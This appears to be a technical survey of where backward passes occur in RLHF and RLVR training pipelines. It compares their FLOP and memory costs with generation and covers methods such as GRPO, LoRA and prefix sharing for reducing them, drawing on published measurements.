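# The Compute Cost of Backward Passes in RLHF and How to Reduce It

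## Where an RLHF pipeline runs backward passes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well on the second model. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes it as dominant for alignment, which means making a model behave as people want. RLHF also needs a lot of hardware. A single training step can involve four large models, and the ones being trained need an extra computation, the backward pass, on top of the computation needed to run them.

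### Forward passes, backward passes and the policy gradient

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, a forward pass takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Training software then computes the loss, a single number that is lower when the output is better. The backward pass works from the loss back towards the input, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. These derivatives make up the gradient, which an optimiser uses to update the weights.

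The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, so the hardware has to store them until they are used. During inference, it can discard them as it goes. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning, identifies activation memory as the bottleneck of the backward stage because, with long responses, it often runs out before arithmetic becomes the limit.

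Reinforcement learning adds some vocabulary. The policy is the language model under training (systems papers usually call it the actor). A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to a token it produced: about −0.69 for a token at probability 0.5, about −4.6 for one at 0.01. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The advantage measures how much better a response, or one token in it, turned out than a baseline expectation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the main algorithms from an update of this shape:

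$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, $a_t$ for the token at position t, $s_t$ for the text before it and $A_t$ for the advantage. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. This takes about three lines of code, which add up the log-probabilities, multiply by the advantage and call the backward function. Only the log-probability needs differentiating, because the advantage is a constant multiplier, and this determines which models in the pipeline need backward passes.

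### The stages of RLHF

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set out the usual three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to reproduce human labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Each answer requires a forward and a backward pass through the model that later becomes the policy.

Next comes the reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single score in place of token probabilities. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. For a prompt x with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

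$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is about 0.31; if it scores one point lower, about 1.31. Lowering this loss takes backward passes through the reward model. OpenAI used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training larger ones could be unstable.

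The last stage is policy optimisation. The fine-tuned model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the fine-tuned model. Developers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the process, though most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models.

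InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is designed to take several gradient steps on one batch of samples, and Lambert puts common practice at one to four. Because the policy changes after the first step, PPO tracks the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A)$, where A is the token's advantage. With ε at 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing any gradient once it has become 20% more likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping gave a normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. PPO also backpropagates through a second large model, the critic, which is used to compute the advantages. The critic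 predicts the reward still to come at each token and learns from its own squared errors. InstructGPT's critic started from the weights of the reward model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic, typically a model about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the rollout gets this value. If one rollout in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio, but *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 in its runs. The extra samples partly offset the compute saved by dropping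 the critic. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question, and by default each one needs its own backward pass through the policy.

### One prompt through one policy step

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a widely used training framework, divides a PPO step into generation, preparation and learning (the update stage). *ReaL* (2024), another training system, divides the same step into six calls on four models.

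The policy first generates a response. One forward pass processes the prompt and produces the first token, and each later token requires one more pass, so a response of about 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes in sequence. This step computes no gradients.

In the preparation stage, three other models each run a single forward pass over the finished text, processing all the tokens together. The reward model scores the text, and the critic predicts a value at every token. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, computes a log-probability for every token, and the training code subtracts a penalty from the reward where the policy has diverged from the reference model. Some pipelines also run a forward pass through the policy to compute the log-probabilities used in PPO's ratio.

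Backward passes begin only at this point. The policy runs a forward pass over the whole text, this time keeping its activations, then a backward pass, and the optimiser updates its weights. The critic does the same with its own loss. One answer therefore takes two backward passes, or eight if PPO goes over the batch four times, since every further update needs a new forward and backward pass with the changed weights. Comparing two backward passes with more than 200 forward passes by count alone understates their share of the compute, because a backward pass processes the entire text while a generation pass processes one new token.

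| Model | Generation | Preparation | Update stage | Backward passes in the policy step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | About one forward pass per token | In some pipelines, one forward pass | Forward and backward | Yes |
| Critic (PPO only) | None | One forward pass | Forward and backward | Yes |
| Reward model | None | One forward pass | None | No |
| Reference model | None | One forward pass | None | No |

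The critic's row is easy to overlook. *Jet-RL* (2026) lists the critic among the four models of a PPO pipeline but mentions only the policy in the update phase, whereas *HetRL* (2025), like Sheng and colleagues, describes both models as being trained. The omission can matter a good deal because the two models may differ in size. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter critic and reward model. In such a run, the critic would account for most of the backward computation, so trimming only the policy's backward passes would leave most of it in place.

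The reward model's row follows from the mathematics. The aim of the policy step is to raise the average reward of the responses that the policy samples, and the policy's weights affect that average only by making some responses more likely and others less. Lambert's derivation uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ to turn the gradient of the average into

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

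with R the reward of the whole response. R enters as a number. Nothing in the formula asks how the reward model arrived at it, so nothing has to travel backward through the reward model, which normally stays frozen throughout this stage. (A few methods do send gradients through it; standard PPO and GRPO do not.) The GPUs need to hold only its weights, with no gradients or optimiser state, and the same goes for the reference model. The reward model's backward passes belong to its own earlier training. That holds even for the iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which returns to the reward model between rounds and trains it further on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data: the two kinds of training alternate, and each has its own backward passes.

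### The claim that backward passes are the expensive part

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, March 2026) proposed the Kondo gate, which uses the forward pass to decide which samples get a backward pass. The first version of the paper suggested RLHF as a natural application because backward passes "through large reward and policy models are especially expensive" there. The later version shortens "large reward and policy models" to "large models".

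The revised wording is better. If the original wording describes the policy step, it implies a backward pass through the reward model, which that step normally doesn't include, so a reader who planned for savings there would not find them. The original could also refer to the reward model's own training stage, or loosely to a critic that began as a copy of the reward model. But neither version of the paper supports the remark with a measurement. Osband's experiments use networks of around 100,000 parameters and count the gradient terms that the gate keeps, not elapsed time, and the later version leaves open whether the gains hold in large models.

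"Especially expensive" can also mean two different things: that a backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass over the same text, which few would dispute, or that backward passes take up a large share of the time for a whole training step. The potential saving depends on the second. If generation takes most of the time, even eliminating backward passes entirely would save less than half of it. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously, since *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats generation as the bottleneck of the entire process. The claim to test is therefore that backward passes, through the policy and any critic, take up most of the time in RLHF training.

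Most of the recent measurements that could settle this come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLHF. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a function that checks the answer. A verifiably correct response earns a fixed reward, and any other earns zero. The checker might compare a final answer with the known one, run unit tests on a program, or use formal verification tools, as in the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The substitution works because the policy gradient needs only a number from the scorer. It also removes reward-model training and its backward passes.

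*Tulu 3* trained with PPO, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) reports that most current RLVR systems use GRPO, which also removes the critic. According to Lambert, many systems drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model too, so they no longer need that model and use only a policy and a checker.

The policy update in RLVR has the same steps as in RLHF: a forward pass over the sampled responses, a backward pass and an optimiser step. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes the stages in the same way for PPO, GRPO and DAPO (a later variant of GRPO). An RLVR measurement of the compute needed to update a policy of a given size on responses of a given length should therefore also apply to RLHF. However, the update's share of the whole training step could be quite different, because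 an RLVR run with GRPO has no critic to update and often generates long chains of reasoning. Both increase the share spent on generation, so a PPO run with a large critic and short chat answers could spend a larger share on updates.

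## Counting the operations and memory of one training step

Counting floating-point additions and multiplications (FLOPs) gives a first estimate of the backward pass's share of a training step without a profiler. The count ignores how efficiently each stage uses the hardware, so a stage's share of FLOPs may differ from its share of elapsed time. It still gives an upper bound on the arithmetic that any method could remove.

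### Two operations per weight forward, four backward

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying activations by weight matrices. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token. An 8-billion-parameter model processing 1,000 tokens performs about 16 trillion FLOPs.

The backward pass has two products to compute where the forward pass had one. If a layer computes Y = XW, with activations X and weights W, then backpropagation arrives with the gradient of the loss with respect to Y and computes

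$$\nabla_X = \nabla_Y W^\top, \qquad \nabla_W = X^\top \nabla_Y$$

The activation gradient $\nabla_X$ passes to the layer below, which needs it to compute its own gradients, and the weight gradient $\nabla_W$ goes to the optimiser. Each gradient's matrix product involves matrices of the same sizes as the forward product, so each takes another 2N operations per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, works through this calculation. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the 6N estimate standard.

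The rule leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because attention's matrix products involve no weights. *CWM* (2025) puts the missing training compute at 6SdL operations per token, for sequence length S, width d and L layers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 32 layers of width 4,096, this adds less than 2% at 1,000 tokens and about 26% at 16,000, and it equals the 6N term at roughly 61,000. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the crossover at eight times the width, about 33,000 tokens here, because it also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. Attention's backward pass also takes about twice as much compute as its forward pass, so long sequences increase the compute for every stage without much changing each stage's share of the total.

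To save memory, training software often discards most activations during the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass of 2N operations, which raises the update from 6N to 8N. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) observed 30–40% longer execution times with full recomputation, close to the one-third increase that the count predicts. They removed over 90% of that overhead by splitting activations across GPUs more thoroughly and recomputing only part of the attention block. Recomputation counts as part of the backward pass because a rollout that gets no backward pass doesn't need it. This is why Osband treats the textbook ratio of two between backward and forward compute as a minimum.

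In mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks (experts), N in the operation count is the number of parameters active for one token. The memory count includes all parameters, because the GPUs have to hold every expert.

### The budget for one token

If the policy and the reward model have N parameters each, prompts are short, and every sampled token goes through one update, then generation takes 2N operations per token, reward scoring 2N, the update's forward pass 2N, and its backward pass 4N. The backward pass is the largest item, at 40% of the 10N total.

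Published budgets use the same arithmetic. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts 10N, but with a reference model in place of this example's reward model, and 8N without the reference model. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 8N as well. At 8N, the usual figure for RLVR when the checker takes little compute, the backward pass is exactly half of the total.

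A reference model adds 2N. A critic of the same size adds 8N, with 2N for predicting values and 6N for its own update. Going over the batch four times, as PPO can, multiplies both updates by four and doesn't change the other terms. Together, these additions bring the total to 56N, of which backward passes account for 32N, or 57%.

| Pipeline, equal-sized models | Outside the update | Update, forward | Update, backward | Total | Backward share | Share with full recomputation |
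|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and checker | 2N | 2N | 4N | 8N | 50% | 60% |
| Policy and reward model | 4N | 2N | 4N | 10N | 40% | 50% |
| The same plus reference model | 6N | 2N | 4N | 12N | 33% | 43% |
| The same plus critic | 8N | 4N | 8N | 20N | 40% | 50% |
| The same with four passes over the batch | 8N | 16N | 32N | 56N | 57% | 67% |

There is a simple test for when the backward pass becomes the majority. Let b be the number of backward passes that each rollout gets, over all trained models, and f the number of forward passes outside the update stage, with generation counting as one. The backward share is

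$$\frac{4b}{2f + 6b}$$

which exceeds one half when b is greater than f. The full PPO step has b = 8 and f = 4. The 10N pipeline has b = 1 and f = 2. With full recomputation the condition loosens to 2b > f. However many passes PPO makes, the share never goes above two thirds, or three quarters with recomputation, because every backward pass brings a forward pass with it.

The compute saved by not training on a rollout depends on whether the accompanying forward pass is also skipped. If the rollout is rejected before the update stage, the saving is 6N per token. If the training forward pass must run first, the saving is 4N. In the 10N pipeline, training on a quarter of the rollouts leaves an average of 5.5N per token in the first case and 7N in the second.

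In real pipelines, the update's share of compute can be higher or lower than these round numbers. Long prompts raise it, because the trainer normally processes the prompt and response together. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) therefore counts only response tokens for generation, but all tokens for the update. A large scorer lowers the update's share. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) paired a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its answer. The runs that earned the most training reward spent about 44% of their compute on updates, compared with 72% with simple rule-based rewards. Wilhelm and Kao attribute the difference to the reward model using part of a fixed compute budget, and they warn against concluding that such training needs less learning.

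Discarding rollouts can make the backward pass's share of compute much smaller. In the agent training described in *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation accounted for 89% of the FLOPs and training for 11%. That run already dropped any group whose rollouts all earned the same reward, since GRPO gives them zero advantage. At 2N FLOPs per token for generation and 6N for training, these percentages imply that the run processed about 24 tokens in generation for each one it trained on. They also imply that the backward pass took roughly 7% of the FLOPs, so choosing backward passes more carefully could have saved very little.

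### What the backward pass needs in memory

Training a model takes memory for its weights, gradients, optimiser state and stored activations. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter in a typical recipe, excluding activations: 2 for the 16-bit weights, 4 for a more precise copy that keeps small updates from rounding away, 4 for gradients, and 8 for the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 144 GB before activations, more than one 80 GB GPU holds.

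Activations come on top and grow with the length of the text. Korthikanti and colleagues derive the bytes stored per layer as

$$sbh\left(34 + 5\frac{as}{h}\right)$$

for b sequences of s tokens, in a model of width h with a attention heads. The second term is the cost of storing whole attention matrices, and current software avoids it by computing attention in small pieces. The 34sbh that remains comes to about 71 GB for a single 16,000-token rollout through the 8-billion-parameter model. (The formula describes a GPT-3-style layer, so for a Llama it is only approximate.) With full recomputation, the GPU keeps just the input to each layer, at 2 bytes per number.

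| Item, for an 8-billion-parameter model | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 16 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 32 GB |
| Gradients | 32 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 64 GB |
| Activations for one 16,000-token rollout, all stored | 71 GB |
| Activations for the same rollout, layer inputs only | 4 GB |
| Output scores over the vocabulary, two copies | 16 GB |

The last row counts the memory for the scores the model produces for each of 128,256 possible tokens at every position. The loss calculation holds two copies of these scores. Bekman and colleagues avoid most of this memory use by computing the loss in slices. Without slicing or recomputation, training on this one rollout takes about 232 GB, whereas running the model forward takes 16 GB for the weights, plus a cache and working space.

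The fixed part of the memory depends heavily on the training recipe. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a recipe that uses less memory by keeping everything in 16 bits, using an optimiser that stores one value per weight, and applying each gradient as soon as the backward pass produces it. This needs 4 bytes per parameter, or 32 GB in the example, so activations become the main memory problem much sooner.

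The fixed part of memory stays the same when fewer rollouts get a backward pass. Activation memory depends on how many tokens a GPU processes at once. If the GPU already processes rollouts one at a time, skipping half of them saves arithmetic but doesn't lower peak memory unless the longest rollout is among those skipped.

Similarly, communication between GPUs does not always fall with the number of tokens. When each GPU trains on different rollouts, the GPUs must sum their gradients before the optimiser step. The gradients for this model take up 32 GB, and in the usual ring scheme each GPU sends nearly twice that. This exchange happens once per optimiser step, however few rollouts contributed. If the GPUs instead divide each layer's matrices among them, they exchange activations and activation gradients four times per layer over one forward and backward pass together, and this traffic falls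 with the number of tokens.

### Dropping the critic

Several changes reduce the compute needed for each update while still training on every sampled token. Once they are in place, training on only a selection of the samples saves less compute.

The clearest case is GRPO, which removes the critic. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole difference in compute and memory between PPO and GRPO, for the same number of rollouts, to the critic's forward and backward passes and the memory for its state. In the equal-sized example, removing the critic reduces a one-pass step from 20N to 12N and a four-pass step from 56N to 30N, and it halves the backward-pass compute in both. Excluding activations, PPO's four models need 320 GB (144 GB for each trained model and 16 GB for each frozen one), and removing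 the critic reduces this to 176 GB. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter critic, the critic accounts for ten of every eleven backward FLOPs.

GRPO's extra rollouts reduce that saving. Besta and colleagues also say that the critic makes gradients less noisy and attributes reward to individual tokens better, which is why some reasoning systems have gone back to using one.

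### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, so the layer uses W + γBA, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters and γ is a constant. The frozen weights need no weight gradients, but the backward pass must still compute activation gradients because the adapters in earlier layers depend on them. The backward pass therefore drops from 4N to a little over 2N, and the update from 6N to a little over 4N. For an n-by-n matrix and adapters of rank R, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* derives an exact count of 2n² + 6nR multiply-adds, compared with 3n² for full fine-tuning. With n at 4,096 and R at 32, the ratio is 68%, slightly more than two thirds.

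In the 10N pipeline, adapters reduce the total to about 8N and the backward share to 25%. This reduction is much smaller than one would expect from the number of trained parameters. Multiplying six FLOPs by only the trainable parameters would make the update appear to need almost no compute. Wilhelm and Kao's accounting avoids this error by also counting the work done in the frozen layers.

The memory saving is far larger. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so its gradients and optimiser state take only tens of megabytes. This reduces the fixed memory from 144 GB to little more than the 16 GB of weights. The gradient exchange between GPUs shrinks from 32 GB to about 12 MB. Most of the activation memory is still needed because the gradient still passes through every layer.

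For reinforcement learning on mathematics, Thinking Machines found that adapters matched the performance of full fine-tuning, even at rank 1, with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of problems. Its explanation is that the model learns very little from each rollout in policy gradient training, perhaps one bit when the reward is only right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 samples each would then provide at most 320,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter has almost ten times as many parameters. The match needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and adapters on the attention layers alone did worse. The result probably extends to RLHF, but these experiments don't show it, because they all used problems with checkable answers and a reward model's graded scores could carry more information per rollout.

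Adapters may also make the reference model unnecessary. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in short GRPO runs on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the low rank limited drift enough that dropping the penalty preserved reasoning performance. Removing the reference model would save another 2N.

### Reusing keys and values

During generation, the model computes a key and a value for each token at every layer, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. The serving software caches them so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. Ordinary training doesn't use this cache and instead runs another forward pass over the whole text.

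*MetroRLHF* (Cui and Cheng) keeps the key-value cache and uses it to train on a rollout in blocks, from last to first. For each block, the GPU runs the forward pass using the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, then immediately runs the backward pass and frees the block's activations. The backward pass also produces gradients for the earlier keys and values. The GPU accumulates these and adds them to each earlier block's own gradients when it reaches that block. The blocks must run in reverse order because an early token's gradient depends on every later token that attended to it. This method gives mathematically the same gradient as full-sequence training but keeps only one block's activations in memory at a time.

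On a 32,000-token context with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, full-sequence training peaked at 72.3 GiB of memory and took 2.48 seconds per sequence. Blocks of 1,000 tokens cut the peak to 12.2 GiB but nearly doubled the time, to 4.82 seconds. Blocks of 8,000 tokens gave a better tradeoff, at 29.1 GiB and 2.57 seconds. The 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on a 192 GB GPU with full sequences but fit in 37.2 GiB with the smallest blocks.

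MetroRLHF saves memory, but in the one comparison with a working baseline it never saved time. It does less arithmetic than recomputation because it avoids the extra 2N, but Cui and Cheng's results include no run with recomputation for comparison. They also used rank-4 adapters, so activations took up most of the memory. In the example above, where all 8 billion parameters are trained, removing activations and output scores would free less than 40% of the total. The cached keys and values have to come from the current weights, so the method suits a single update per batch but not PPO's later passes. Supervised training has no such cache, so *Out of the Memory Barrier* (2026), which trains in blocks outside reinforcement learning, has to recompute activations.

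A related idea does remove arithmetic, by processing a GRPO group's shared prompt only once. A standard trainer runs that prompt forward and backward once for every rollout. The prompt carries no loss, but it still needs a backward pass because the response attends to it. *PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) runs the prompt forward once, trains the responses against its stored keys and values, sums the gradients they send back, and then runs the prompt backward once. This gives the correct gradient because, with the forward pass fixed, the prompt's backward pass is linear in the gradients that enter it. If the prompt makes up 80% of each sequence and the group has eight rollouts, the trainer processes 2.4 sequences' worth of tokens instead of eight.

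On a task with long retrieved documents in the prompt, this made policy updates 6.1 times faster and the whole training run 1.9 times faster. The whole run sped up less because faster updates don't shorten the rest of each step. Mathematics and coding tasks gain little because the prompt makes up only about 2% to 8% of the text in the data that Li and colleagues examined.

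## Measuring which stage takes the time

How much a faster update speeds up a whole run depends on the update's share of each step's time. Operation counts are a poor estimate of that share. The update stage does about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, but generation usually takes longer, and in some runs it takes up nearly all of each step's time.

### Why time does not follow the operation count

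Besta and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's work, the total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Depth sets a minimum running time, however many GPUs are available. Generation has great depth because it produces tokens one at a time, each with a forward pass that depends on the tokens before it. The update stage has more work but far less depth, because it processes the finished text all at once.

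Each generation pass is also slow for the amount of arithmetic it does, because the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, estimate the time for a pass as

$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{arithmetic speed}}\right)$$

For example, an 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights. Kim and colleagues' fits for an A100 GPU give an effective bandwidth of about 1,600 GB per second, so reading the weights for each token takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOPs per second. Generating a single 8,000-token response alone therefore takes at least 80 seconds, almost all of it spent reading weights. Training on the same response needs three times the arithmetic but takes about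 3 GPU-seconds at 40% of peak speed.

Batching narrows this gap, because one reading of the weights serves every response in the batch. On the figures above, and ignoring the time spent reading cached keys and values, a GPU needs about 200 responses in progress before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. But the batch shrinks as responses finish. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,453 tokens per second on one generation worker with 24 responses in progress, and 103 on another with only one left.

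A few long responses can hold up the whole batch. In one step that Kim and colleagues timed with a Llama 8B model, half the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 123, so three quarters of the generation time went on the final 1% of responses. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on individual GPUs. During training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

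### Synchronous and asynchronous training

That idle time comes from synchronous training, in which the update can't start until every response in the batch is complete. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the time for a synchronous step as a sum of four phases:

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{generation}} + T_{\text{reward}} + T_{\text{update}} + T_{\text{sync}}$$

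The last term is the time to copy the new weights to the generation software. The phases don't overlap, so each has a definite share of the step's time.

In asynchronous training, generation continues while the trainer works, usually on separate GPUs. Some rollouts therefore come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, gives the usual restriction that the two versions may be at most K updates apart, where the developer sets K.

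Old rollouts can make training unstable. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a few of them can dominate an update. When they corrected for this, asynchronous training reached the same result as synchronous training 2.5 times faster on a long tool-use task. Even so, most large-scale implementations were still synchronous in mid-2026, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

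Shares of elapsed time mean little when stages overlap, because a stage can run for hours without delaying anything. GPU-hours and idle time are more informative for such runs.

### Measured shares

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of open models. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 68,500 GPU-hours for generation and 27,400 for the trainer. Although the run was fully asynchronous, the trainer's GPUs were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. Actual training therefore took roughly 6,900 GPU-hours, a tenth of the time spent on generation.

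Rollouts in that run averaged over 10,000 tokens, but generation also dominated for the 32-billion-parameter chat model, whose training involved far less text. Its trainer and generator used equal GPU-hours, but the generator consumed 4.7 times as much energy.

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a run in which training took longer than generation. They trained two models to reason in Cantonese: one with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They started with school arithmetic and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The 30-billion-parameter run spent 41% of its time on policy training, 28% on computing log-probabilities and 23% on generation. The smaller model's run spent 22% on policy training, 16% on log-probabilities, 37% on generation and 15% on preparing the generation software.

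They then moved both models to six harder kinds of task, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Generation rose to 81% of the median step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for the larger one. Other settings also changed, including the number of GPUs, but Cheng and colleagues attribute the shift to longer reasoning. The larger model's responses averaged only about 3,700 tokens in this stage, but the few that reached the limit took most of the time.

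The table compares these runs with other published measurements, including one from *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The time outside generation includes scoring, log-probabilities and weight transfers as well as the update, so it is only an upper limit on the update's share.

| Source | Policy | Hardware | Response length, in tokens | Algorithm | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
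| Morrison and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B Think | H100s | Mean over 10,000, limit 32,768 | RLVR, asynchronous | 71% of GPU-hours |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 Ascend 910B | Copied from production traffic | GRPO | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 Ascend 910B | The same, lengthened | GRPO | 58% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 8 A100 | Limit 8,000 | GRPO | 64% (58–71%) |
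| Zhang and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | 16,000 | Not specified | Up to 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 L40S | Limit 2,048 | RLHF with a critic | Over 68% |
| He and colleagues | 32B models | Not specified | Limit 16,000 | GRPO | 91% maths, 84% code |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4 H100 | Limit 4,096 | GRPO | 37% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100 | Limit 4,096 | GRPO, adapters | 23% |
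| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 H100 | Limit 16,384 | GRPO | 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 H100 | Limit 16,384 | GRPO, adapters | 87% |

Wang and colleagues' row is the most relevant to Osband's remark about RLHF, because it describes the only pipeline in the table with a reward model and a critic. Generation took over 68% of the time, even though responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. Scoring the responses and updating the policy and the critic took less than a third, so backward passes cannot have taken most of the time. However, this is only one configuration, and its GPUs have much slower memory than an A100 or H100, which slows generation more than the other stages.

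Some of the other figures also call for caution. Kim, Wang, Zhang and He, each writing with colleagues, all propose ways to speed up generation, so they had a reason to study workloads where generation is slow. Zhang and colleagues' 70% figure is a maximum for 16,000-token responses, while the time breakdown they plot comes from a model with a 4,000-token limit. Morrison and Cheng, also writing with colleagues, were not proposing a faster generator, and their long runs show the same pattern.

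Each stage's share of the time can also change during training. Kim and colleagues' 64% is an average over the first 20 steps, and Gholipour and colleagues averaged over the first 60. In He and colleagues' run, the mean response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so an early profile of such a run would understate generation's share later in training.

### When the update stage takes longer

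Short responses increase the update's share of the time, as in Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic run. They also recomputed all activations and turned off sequence packing, which joins short responses into one training sequence to avoid processing padding. Both choices slowed the update, so part of that 41% was probably avoidable without skipping any backward passes.

Repeated passes over the batch can have a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter arithmetic run made one pass, which took 22% of the step. If that step lasted 100 units of time, four passes would take 88 units and everything else 78, so the update's share would rise to 53%. Adding a critic of the same size, also trained four times on each batch, would raise it to about 69%. The same changes matter less when responses are long. In the 30-billion-parameter run with the 16,384-token limit, everything outside generation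 took 13% of the step. Even if all of that were the update, four passes would raise its share only to 38%, and also adding a critic would raise it to 55%.

Long prompts raise the update's share of the time as well as its share of the arithmetic. PrefixFlow sped up updates by 6.1× and the whole run by 1.9× on long documents, so updates took about 57% of the original run, if nothing else in the step changed. Prompts containing images may have a similar effect. In *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026), a GRPO run on eight H200 GPUs spent only about 50 seconds of each 250–280-second step on generation. The remaining 80% or so included work other than updates.

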